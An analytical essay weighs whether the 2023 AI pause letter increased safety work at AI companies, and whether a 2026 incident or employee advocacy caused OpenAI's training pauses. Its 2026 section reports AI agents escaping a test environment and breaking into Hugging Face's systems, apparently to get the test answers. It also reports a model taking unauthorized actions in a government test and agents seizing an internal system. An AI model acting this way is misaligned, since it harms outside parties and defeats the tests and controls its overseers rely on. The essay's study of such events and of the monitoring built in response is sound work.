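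In his review of the letter's first year, Aguirre listed the UK summit, President Biden's executive order on AI and the European Union's AI Act as signs of growing alarm. He wrote that the companies were putting profit above people and reportedly often treated safety as an afterthought, and he concluded that lawmakers would have to impose safety on them. He did not claim that the companies had done more safety work. As the letter's organizer, he had a strong reason to mention an increase if he thought the letter had produced one. But he was also arguing for regulation, and evidence that the companies were improving on their own would have weakened his case.

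If the letter affected safety work, it probably did so indirectly, by raising public concern that led governments to press the companies. This is plausible, but the letter's effect is hard to separate from that of GPT-4, which OpenAI had released eight days earlier. Rob Wiblin, who hosts a podcast for 80,000 Hours, said that he and two colleagues realized that March how many important developments in AI they had never covered, but he did not mention the letter. Many other people could have become worried that month after using GPT-4 or reading about it, even without the letter.

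### What OpenAI gave as its reasons

OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) gives reasons for creating the new team but doesn't mention the letter. OpenAI thought AI much smarter than people could arrive within the decade and might lead to human extinction. The usual way of training models to behave depends on people judging their answers, so it stops working once people can't tell good answers from bad ones. OpenAI planned to build an AI system about as good at alignment research as a human expert, then run it on a huge number of chips.

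OpenAI had published the core of this plan seven months before the letter. *Our approach to alignment research* (2022) describes the same limit on human judgment and the same aim of handing alignment research over to AI. It also says that AI could pose substantial risks to humanity, and that OpenAI was investing too little in interpretability and robustness. Superalignment's program later included both. Jan Leike, who wrote the 2022 plan with two others, was still giving talks on the problem a month before the letter, including *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks* (2023).

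Much of the team also existed already. In *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (Filan, 2023), Leike said that Superalignment was essentially a continuation of OpenAI's "scalable alignment" group from the year before. The team had about 20 people in July 2023 and expected to have perhaps 30 by the end of the year. OpenAI added a new name, a four-year deadline, the chief scientist as joint leader and a pledge of 20% of the compute it had secured to date. The pledge was the largest change on paper, and Leike told Wiblin that it raised OpenAI's investment in alignment by far more than a factor of three.

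Leike also told Wiblin that OpenAI didn't have to make the commitment ("Nobody forced them to"), but the company could still have been responding to public worry. Leike was also promoting a new team and trying to hire for it, so he had reason to present the pledge as a sign of sincere concern.

He told Filan that OpenAI wanted the figure to be large enough to show it was serious, but small enough to leave compute for training frontier models. OpenAI therefore chose the figure partly for its effect on an audience, which could have included people alarmed by the letter, but also politicians, potential recruits and its own staff.

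### Rival causes and their dates

Six other causes could account for more safety work after March 2023, and all of them were already present when the letter came out.

| Possible cause | Evidence from before the letter | What it explains poorly |
|---|---|---|
| Existing plans | OpenAI's August 2022 plan | The size of the 2023 compute pledge |
| Demand for reliable products | Customers preferred models trained with human feedback by 2022 | Research on AI that does not exist yet |
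| Expected regulation | The European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021 | Work that no proposed law required |
| Founders' beliefs | Concern about dangerous AI helped motivate the founding of OpenAI in 2015 | Why the changes came in 2023 |
| Competition for researchers | Former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic in 2021 | Work that companies never publicize |
| General growth | Companies were already hiring and buying chips | A rise in safety's share of the total |

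Commercial demand probably explains the largest increase in staff, at least if safety work is defined broadly enough to include training models with human feedback. This training improves products and takes relatively little compute. In 2022 OpenAI reported that people preferred the answers of InstructGPT, a model trained this way, to those of a model 100 times as large. The training took less than 2% as much compute as the original training of GPT-3.

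After ChatGPT became popular, OpenAI moved this work out of the alignment team. Leike told Filan that it probably occupied more than 100 people by July 2023, and perhaps hundreds. Even 100 is five times the size of the Superalignment team at the time. He attributed the expansion to ChatGPT's success and the effort needed to make the model a good product, so it would have happened without any call for a pause.

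Leike thought the usefulness of human feedback had also made AI companies more willing to fund alignment research in general. But that argument is weaker for Superalignment, which worked on controlling a superintelligence, a problem that OpenAI's models did not yet pose and that customers in 2023 weren't paying to solve.

The founders' beliefs explain such long-term research better than the letter does. At the 2026 trial of his lawsuit against OpenAI, Elon Musk said the company would not exist if the Google cofounder Larry Page had not called him a "speciesist" for caring more about humans than about AI. Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026) calls this an often-told story. Musk has an interest in presenting himself as a champion of safety, but at least some of the founders were discussing the danger long before 2023. By then OpenAI had far more money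 and much more capable models, so the same beliefs could lead to a larger program.

Regulation is only partly a separate explanation, because the letter may have made companies expect stricter rules sooner. If OpenAI created a team to impress lawmakers whom the letter had worried, both the letter and the prospect of regulation caused the decision. The EU's proposal shows only that companies had some reason to prepare for regulation before the letter.

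The way OpenAI presented Superalignment is consistent with competition for researchers. The announcement was also a job advertisement, in which OpenAI told successful machine learning researchers that this was the time to switch to alignment. A large compute pledge would appeal to them because they need chips for their experiments, so OpenAI would have had a reason to promise compute even if the public had shown no interest in AI safety.

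Google DeepMind's AGI safety and alignment team grew by 39% in 2023 and at a yearly rate of about 60% in roughly the first eight months of 2024. This timing looks more like a company expanding after a merger than a sudden reaction to the letter, but it is a rough test because hiring takes time and the team has not published a growth rate for 2022.

### Why comparing companies does not settle it

To measure the letter's effect, researchers would ideally compare the change in safety staffing at companies that faced strong pressure with the change at similar companies that faced little. This method, called difference-in-differences, requires counting safety staff the same way at each company before and after March 2023.

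Suppose a strongly pressured company, Alder, and a less pressured one, Birch, each have 1,000 employees throughout the period.

| Invented company | Safety staff before the letter | Safety staff afterward | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alder, strongly pressured | 5% | 7% | 2 percentage points |
| Birch, less pressured | 4% | 5.5% | 1.5 percentage points |
| Difference between the changes | | | 0.5 percentage points |

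Birch stands in for what would have happened at Alder without the extra pressure. Birch's safety share rose by 1.5 points, so Alder's would have risen from 5% to 6.5% anyway. Alder's share reached 7%, so the estimated effect is half a percentage point, or five people.

This assumes that both shares would otherwise have risen by the same number of percentage points. They might instead have risen by the same proportion. Birch's share grew by 37.5%, and the same growth would have taken Alder's from 5% to almost 6.9%. The estimated effect would then be about an eighth of a percentage point, or roughly one person. Data from several years before the letter could show which assumption fits better, but the companies have not published any.

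The comparison has worse problems with the real companies. The letter addressed every AI lab, and every company that trains frontier AI had heard of it, so researchers have no unexposed company to compare them with. If the letter raised the safety share by 1.5 points at Alder and by 1 point at Birch, the comparison would give only half a point and miss most of the effect.

There are also too few companies to test statistically whether the letter had an effect. xAI was just starting when the letter came out, which leaves four of the five main companies to compare. Even if the letter had no effect, the company under the most pressure would have a one in four chance of showing the largest increase. Social scientists usually want the chance of such a false result to be no more than one in 20, which would take at least 20 companies. OpenAI was probably under the most pressure because the signatories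 had named GPT-4, but ChatGPT and the crisis on its board later that year could also explain changes there.

Movement of staff between companies can even reverse the result. Suppose five of Alder's 70 safety staff had come from Birch. If they had stayed at Birch, Alder would have ended with 65 and Birch with 60. Alder's share would have risen by 1.5 points and Birch's by 2, and the estimated effect would have been minus half a point. Researchers at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic do change employers, sometimes because another company seems to take safety more seriously.

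Finally, nobody has a reliable count of each company's safety staff in early 2023. If Alder's true starting share was 5.5% instead of 5%, its increase would match Birch's and the effect would disappear. The real figures are uncertain by much more than half a percentage point.

A researcher could track one company's safety hiring each month and look for a jump after the letter, which would avoid comparing companies. Archived job advertisements or employment dates on LinkedIn might provide the data. But GPT-4 came out in the same month as the letter, and hiring usually takes months, so a jump in the summer of 2023 could be a response to either.

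### Tracing decisions through documents and testimony

Reconstructing particular decisions, which political scientists call process tracing, would be more useful. For the Superalignment pledge, a researcher would want to know who first proposed giving alignment 20% of the compute, when they proposed it, and what persuaded the people who had to approve it.

A budget draft from February 2023 that already included the 20% would almost rule out the letter as the cause. An April message in which an executive cited the letter and approved a request that OpenAI had refused in January would be strong evidence that the letter was the cause. The public announcement didn't mention the letter, but that is much weaker evidence because companies rarely credit their critics.

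The 2022 plan and Leike's talk show how far the research program had developed before the letter, and Leike explained in interviews how the new team related to the old one. Public documents contain little about the decision to pledge the compute.

The trial produced sworn testimony about safety at OpenAI, but not about whether the pause letter caused changes there. Rosie Campbell, a former safety employee, testified that she left at the end of 2024 after OpenAI had disbanded two safety teams, according to Courthouse News. Tasha McCauley, a former board member, said the board had not been confident that it was properly informed. If she is right, even board members might not know why executives increased or cut a team's resources.

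The judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, also limited what the witnesses could discuss. *Elon Musk gets testy on the stand* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that she told the lawyers to keep AI's dangers to humanity out of the trial. The case concerned the company's change from a nonprofit to a profit-seeking business, so neither side needed to establish why OpenAI had created Superalignment. The testimony is therefore better evidence of what happened to the safety teams than of whether the letter influenced them.

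In court, OpenAI's lawyer, William Savitt, asked Musk why he had not disclosed his plans for xAI when he signed the letter. Musk called it "just an open, non-binding letter" with hundreds of other signatories, according to a repost of The Verge's coverage, *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle*. His answer suggests that he did not consider himself bound by the letter, but he had reason to play it down because Savitt was accusing him of hypocrisy. The exchange does not show how OpenAI's executives reacted to the letter.

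Leike, Ilya Sutskever and the executives who controlled the compute budget could say when the 20% figure first came up. Dated emails or budget drafts would be better evidence, because people may not remember the order of events from several years ago, and some now work for OpenAI's competitors.

### What studies of boycotts suggest

Research on how companies respond to activists gives some idea of when pressure works. In *A Political Mediation Model of Corporate Response to Social Movement Activism* (2008), Brayden King, a professor of management at Northwestern University, studied why some companies give in to boycotts. He argued that a boycott threatens resources such as a company's money and reputation. Much of the threat comes through media coverage. About a quarter of the boycotted companies conceded, according to a summary from the Scholars Strategy Network, which publicizes academic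 research.

That quarter can't be used as the probability that the pause letter worked, because the signatories did not ask anyone to stop using ChatGPT and so posed no direct threat to OpenAI's revenue. Their main demand would also have cost companies much more than many boycotters' demands. A company can stop buying from a particular supplier and still sell its products, but a pause would have interrupted the work that the AI companies' future revenue depended on. By King's measure the letter failed, since no company conceded. Additional safety work would at most have been a substitute for what the signatories had asked for.

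Research on the role of the media applies better to the pause letter. King (2011) distinguishes disruption of a company's market from unwanted attention that can damage its image, and finds that both depend heavily on which company activists choose. The pause letter received extensive coverage but was addressed to a whole industry, so no company had to explain why it alone had refused, and each could point out that its competitors were also continuing.

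Activism can also influence companies through third parties. King and Ion Bogdan Vasi found that companies facing many challenges from environmental activists received worse environmental risk ratings, which later hurt their financial performance, according to the Scholars Strategy Network. Governments may have played a similar part for AI companies in 2023. If the letter made officials more worried, an AI company might have expanded its safety work to reassure them, even though its customers were happy. But investors kept putting money into AI that year, so there was little sign of a financial penalty.

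King told the Northwestern Institute for Policy Research that activism may be losing its effect because the public cannot pay attention to any one controversy for long, and that companies might do better to "wait it out". The AI companies could do this in 2023 because the signatories had no direct way to penalize a company that kept training. But public interest in AI safety lasted more than a few months, partly because the companies' own products sustained it.

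### Announcements without resources

The letter could have led companies to announce more safety work than they funded. Companies under public pressure get credit for what outsiders can see, and a new team is easier to see than its compute budget. According to the Scholars Strategy Network, studies of boycotts find that companies with a good reputation to protect are the most likely to respond by publicizing their good works.

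Superalignment fits this hypothesis fairly well. The pledge covered only compute that OpenAI already had or had ordered by July 2023. But a Center for AI Safety newsletter said the team had "20% of OpenAI's compute", and Wiblin said in his introduction that the project would receive over 20% of the company's computing resources. Even specialists credited OpenAI with a larger promise than it had made. Kahn's sources later said the team had received far less than its members expected.

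That July, the entrepreneur Liron Shapira argued in The Information that OpenAI should pause instead of trying to harness superintelligence. In his view, the company's new team did not do what the signatories had asked, however much compute it received.

Superalignment had about 20 researchers and published research, so it was more than an announcement. OpenAI's pledge was also public, unlike an internal budget decision. Senators could therefore ask whether the company would keep it, and reporters could investigate whether it had, although this scrutiny came too late to help the team.

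### Money for the race

The letter may also have made AI more attractive to investors. According to Axios, some critics at the time accused the signatories of hype, saying they exaggerated what existing language models could do. A warning that the next models might outsmart people could persuade an investor that the technology would be extremely valuable.

If the letter drew investment to AI companies, it might have increased both safety work and the danger. For example, if it brought in an extra $1 billion and the companies spent 5% of that on safety, safety work would gain $50 million. The other $950 million would go to everything else, much of it to building more capable models. Counting safety staff would capture the increase in safety work but not the increase in other spending.

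Musk's behavior does not show that the letter caused anything. He signed it at about the time he incorporated xAI, so he was probably already planning the company. Axios reported that Savitt implied in court that Musk feared AI more whenever somebody else controlled it. The judge told Musk's lawyers that their client had created a company in "the exact same space" despite the risks he described.

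There is better evidence that general concern about AI has added competitors. Fear of what Google might build helped motivate the founding of OpenAI, and similar concerns led to Anthropic and, at least by Musk's account, xAI. But OpenAI and Anthropic were training large models before the pause letter.

The letter probably contributed little to investment compared with ChatGPT, which had already shown investors four months earlier that there was demand. Aguirre wrote of vast investments in infrastructure during the year after the letter, but commercial success is enough to explain them.

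## Whether an incident or advocacy led OpenAI to pause training in 2026

OpenAI paused some of its AI training in the summer of 2026. The order of events is much better documented than anything the companies did after the 2023 pause letter. The first pauses came within days of OpenAI discovering that its own models had broken into another company's systems, and before more than a thousand employees of AI companies published a letter about slowing down. That letter may have influenced a later, wider pause, but OpenAI has not said when that pause began.

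### From Anthropic's call to OpenAI's pause

On June 4, Anthropic published a post by its cofounder Jack Clark and Marina Favaro, who leads the Anthropic Institute. They argued that AI was already speeding up its own development and might soon be able to design its successors. Quartz (2026) reported that Anthropic wanted the world to "have the option to slow or temporarily pause" frontier development, and Clark told CNN that the industry had a gas pedal but no brake. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* calls Anthropic the first frontier lab to ask explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause. In February, Anthropic had dropped its own promise to pause alone.

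The Hugging Face incident followed in July. OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of several models with some safeguards switched off. One was a research model it never meant to release. AI agents running on these models got out of the test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, apparently to find the answers to the test. Hugging Face reported the break-in on July 16 without knowing who was behind it. Five days later, OpenAI announced that its models were responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

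Employees of the leading AI companies published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier" on July 28 with 1,134 signatures, and the count soon passed 1,200. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately slowing automated AI research. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by thezvi, reprints the full text and points out that the signatories were asking for preparation for future coordination, not a slowdown now. They did not ask their employers to stop training, hire safety staff or spend more on safety.

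| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| June 4 | Anthropic calls for an option to slow or pause |
| July 16 | Hugging Face reports a break-in by an unidentified AI agent |
| July 19–20 | OpenAI stops the hacking test and restricts its research systems |
| July 21 | OpenAI announces that its models were responsible |
| July 25 | OpenAI stops all training of the research model |
| July 28 | Employees publish "Pacing the Frontier" |
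| July 31 | Democrats in the House of Representatives write to OpenAI about the incident |
| August 7 | OpenAI says it cannot rule out "critical" hacking ability in its next model, Astra |
| August 18 | OpenAI reveals a two-week pause in some training and says its largest planned run is on hold |
| About September 1 | Anthropic reveals that it also paused some training |

### When the pause began

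OpenAI stopped several kinds of work at different times. The earliest stop may have been unrelated to Hugging Face. OpenAI said in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*, published on July 20, 2026, that it had already suspended internal access to a model built for long tasks because the model had failed in ways that earlier tests had missed.

According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, staff then began shutting down the hacking test on July 19 and had blocked it completely by the next day. By July 23 they had shut down nearly all work involving the family of research models behind most of the break-in. On July 25, three days before the letter came out, OpenAI stopped all training of the model responsible and of models derived from it.

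The two-week pause that OpenAI announced in August was separate from the stop of July 25. It applied to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error to earn rewards, and to the newest models "intended for deployment", according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). The research model stopped on July 25 was never intended for deployment.

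OpenAI gave no start date for the two-week pause, but it described the pause as finished on August 18, so it must have started by August 4. If the pause was a response to the incident, it started no earlier than July 20, when OpenAI first linked its models to the break-in. The letter came out midway between those two dates, so it could have come before or after the decision to pause.

Forkast reported that the pause followed OpenAI's finding about Astra on August 7. But a two-week pause could not have begun after the finding and ended by the announcement, because the two were only 11 days apart. OpenAI staff had also told a security conference earlier that week that the company was "consciously slowing down research", according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

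The finding about Astra did cause further stops. OpenAI suspended any work with the model that did not meet stricter security rules, and a significant amount was still suspended on August 18. OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run was also on hold then, though the company has not said when it decided to hold it. Because the run had not started, the hold delayed training but did not interrupt it.

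### The reasons OpenAI and Anthropic gave

In its August post, OpenAI gave two main reasons for slowing down, the Hugging Face incident and the evidence about Astra, and said that rapid progress in its own research added to the urgency. But the company told reporters the same day that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically" (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*). In late July, Altman had said that the incident had forced OpenAI to pause training. His earlier remark is probably the better explanation for the first pauses, because a company preparing to sell shares may prefer to present a pause as planned policy instead of an emergency.

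Another documented cause of the slowdown on Astra was OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which required the company to hold back a model with critical hacking ability until it had adequate safeguards. OpenAI adopted the framework nine months after the pause letter. No public document shows that the 2023 calls for a pause encouraged OpenAI to write it, but if they did, they also contributed to the 2026 slowdown. The rule also left room for judgment, because OpenAI had only failed to rule out the dangerous ability, and a less worried company might have asked for more tests before slowing down.

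By contrast, Anthropic said on August 14 that its most capable models would not require a pause if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*. About two weeks later, it revealed that it had paused training of unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents reported in late July, including one in which its model Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions during a British government test. If the pause started after those reports and lasted at least three weeks, it was still under way when Anthropic said that no pause was required. Both statements can be true, since a company may stop training when its rules do not require it to, but the August 14 statement gave a misleading picture of what Anthropic was doing.

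Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, regarded OpenAI's pause as a good sign. She said pacing means that companies give themselves enough time to meet reasonable safety standards, whether by choice or because they are forced to, rather than delaying for a fixed period. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who cofounded a nonprofit that works on AI standards, called the pauses a good first step but wanted predictable, verifiable pacing across the industry instead of one-off decisions. He also thought that serious preventive controls still seemed to be missing. Both were judging the pause as a safety measure, not explaining its cause.

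### Weighing the possible causes

The incident is the best explanation for the stops between July 19 and July 25. They came first, and they applied to the test and the models involved. On June 27 a security alert had led staff to the same hacking test, and they decided it did not need to stop. In early July they found that agents had taken control of an internal system, and OpenAI resumed its hacking tests within two days of shutting that system down. Anthropic's call for a way to pause was already public on both occasions, but OpenAI stopped the research model's training only after it learned that its agents had harmed another company.

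*OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reports that an anonymous source told Axios the incident had started a broader change in how the labs thought about developing more powerful models safely. But an incident does not always lead to a pause. Meta disclosed in early August that one of its models had hacked an outside system during a test. In a September 2 review of the pauses, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, Nolan (2026) counted only OpenAI and Anthropic among the leading labs that had revealed one. Meta may have paused without saying so, or it may have judged its incident less serious.

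Some people in the industry credited the letter. Roon, a pseudonymous OpenAI employee who had signed it, wrote: "Pacing the frontier success story?" The letter came too late to have caused the first stops, but it may have affected the length of the two-week pause, the decision to delay the largest run, or the way OpenAI presented both. OpenAI called its August measures "pacing", the same word the signatories had used, which is better evidence that the letter influenced the announcement than that it influenced the decision to stop.

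Staff pressure is harder to date than the letter, because employees could have raised their concerns privately weeks before they signed it. By the evening of July 28, 350 OpenAI employees had signed, about 3% of the people who listed the company as their employer on LinkedIn. They included its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, its chief research officer, Mark Chen, and its head of safety, Saachi Jain. Those three had far more say over training than most of their colleagues, so the signatories' influence was greater than their 3% share.

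Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that more researchers would have left OpenAI without a pause. This is plausible, since several senior safety staff had recently left, but he offered no direct evidence that OpenAI's leaders paused to keep staff. Dan Shipper, who runs the media company Every, said researchers were worried because the problem had turned out to be longer-lasting and more widespread than they first thought. If so, the incident caused much of the pressure from staff to pause.

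At first, outsiders mainly pressed OpenAI for information. By July 24, executives at other AI companies were demanding more details of the attack, Fortune (2026) reported. A week later, House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2026) sent a letter questioning how carefully OpenAI secured and monitored its tests. Both came after OpenAI had shut down the test, and the letter also came after the research model's training had stopped.

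Fear of regulation could have contributed to the later stops. By August 10, members of Congress were promoting an "AI Kill Switch" bill, and the White House was setting up a process for reviewing new models before release. OpenAI told the administration that it planned to delay Astra, so it was paying attention to the government. But it also held back training that the public would not have known about. A company worried only about regulators could have delayed the release and continued that training in private, so OpenAI probably took the technical danger seriously too.

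A lawsuit that California filed against OpenAI in November may make public the internal records that would show when the two-week pause started. The state's attorney general described the Hugging Face incident as one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

### Advocates who run the companies

In 2023 most people asking for a pause were outside the leading companies. Altman dismissed the pause letter as "missing most technical nuance about where we need the pause", according to Forkast. In 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed "Pacing the Frontier", and OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed it within hours. Altman said OpenAI had helped shape its wording.

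The letter on pacing was therefore partly a product of company policy, and researchers cannot treat it as outside pressure on OpenAI the way they could the pause letter. Pachocki signed it and, three weeks later, briefed reporters on OpenAI's pause in training. He probably supported both because he was worried about the same models. If so, the letter and the pause would have come close together even if the letter had changed nothing.

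According to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, former Microsoft executive Steven Sinofsky objected that the signatories could "just stop" because the companies were theirs. The objection is much fairer to chief executives than to junior engineers, who have no power to stop a training run. Even executives have a reason to want an agreement, because a company that slows down alone may lose customers to its rivals. But OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some training that summer before any agreement existed, so competition did not prevent every pause.

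Amodei went further on September 12 in his essay "We Must Pace the Frontier". He argued that an extra year or two before models reached critical abilities would greatly reduce the risk of disaster, if companies used the time for alignment research. He was concerned mainly because AI had been improving much faster since about the start of the summer by helping to build its successors, and because agents had attacked targets at Hugging Face that nobody had asked them to attack. The essay is more evidence that the incident led to advocacy as well as to changes in company policy.

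Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed with Amodei that commercial competition makes the danger worse, but objected to letting the industry regulate itself. He pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares. An industry-wide slowdown could help preserve its lead. This is a good reason to want outside checks on any agreement, but it does not explain why Anthropic stopped some of its own training that summer, when its rivals had not promised to wait.

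### What was done and what was promised

A pause does not by itself add resources to safety work. Staff and chips may move to safety research for a few weeks and then return to their previous work. According to its August account, OpenAI moved safety and alignment work into its new, more secure systems first, so those researchers could resume before many of their colleagues. OpenAI did not say how much extra compute they received or whether they kept it.

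OpenAI's spending on the new monitoring, which has a 20% compute overhead, is more likely to last than its spending on investigating the break-in. OpenAI requires the monitoring whenever models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools in reinforcement learning or tests, and will keep paying for it as long as the rule stays in force. The investigation was a one-time expense, and experts told Fortune that its compute probably cost between $4 million and $15 million.

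The largest known transfer of staff began in April, before the incident, when Anthropic started moving about 150 product engineers to security work. That is more than the 119 safety staff Glass.ai had found at the company in March. If each engineer costs $1 million a year, which is a guess, the group costs $150 million a year. The move began two months before Anthropic's call for an option to pause and three months before the employees' letter, so neither can have caused it. A more likely reason is how good Anthropic's Mythos model was at finding security flaws, which the company had just disclosed. These engineers add to safety work but not to safety research, and some may later return to products.

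Amodei promised in his essay that Anthropic would give outside evaluators permanent, employee-level access to check its safety practices, with desks, badges and company laptops, according to Associated Press' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Says AI Industry Needs to Slow Down* (2026). This could add people to safety work. His plan also calls for common safety standards among companies and coordination between countries, which depend on rivals and governments. Altman replied the same day that OpenAI would also commit to evaluators with "employee-like access", as quoted in Financial Express' *‘We must slow the pace’*.

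OpenAI had already tried something similar. METR and Redwood Research each sent it one researcher for a trial between July 21 and August 11, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. The trial started a week before the letter and almost two months before Amodei's essay, so neither was needed to get OpenAI to let in outside researchers.

On November 16 OpenAI signed agreements with four organizations, whose terms thezvi describes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Apollo Research will have six people at OpenAI for four months, checking whether models could secretly work against the company and whether its safeguards would detect this. METR will look for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a narrower task than METR had proposed. Transluce has six weeks to assess the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests,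 and Goodfire will study the inner workings of models during training.

Apollo's six people will do two person-years of work in four months, about 17 times as much as the summer trial involved. While the project lasts, they are equal to only 3% of OpenAI's safety staff of roughly 200. The evaluators work for other organizations, so they do not increase that staff. Goodfire comes closest to adding safety research because its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, but that also makes it less useful as an independent check.

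The agreements also do not match what Altman promised. The evaluators cannot read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, and Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee the company has not already approved. Tomek Korbak, one of the three safety researchers OpenAI fired in October, called the promise of employee-like access an "awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to drop quietly. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such work and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Korbak has a dispute with the company, but the published terms support his description of the access.

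OpenAI said the assessments also supported its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, voluntary promises AI companies made to the Trump administration in September. The November agreements were therefore at least partly a response to government pressure, as well as to the incident and Altman's promise.

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI, agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, a deadline set by the White House, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later.

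| Step | Done by early December 2026 | Promised or uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's monitoring | Required for its stronger models since August | Whether the rule lasts |
| Anthropic's security staff | About 150 engineers moved, starting in April | Whether they stay |
| Evaluators at OpenAI | A three-week trial and four signed agreements | Published findings and wider access |
| Evaluators at Anthropic | A public commitment | Permanent, employee-level access |
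| White House agreement | Six companies agreed to deadlines | Safety teams and auditors by December 31 |

The promise to form safety teams may change little at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which already have them. It could matter much more at SpaceX, because reviewers for the Future of Life Institute found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI in 2026. A company could meet the deadline by renaming an existing group, so the number of people it hires or transfers will be better evidence than the announcement of a team. Auditors would be a new expense for a company that has none, but they will check safety work done by others, and how much they find will depend on what the company lets them see.
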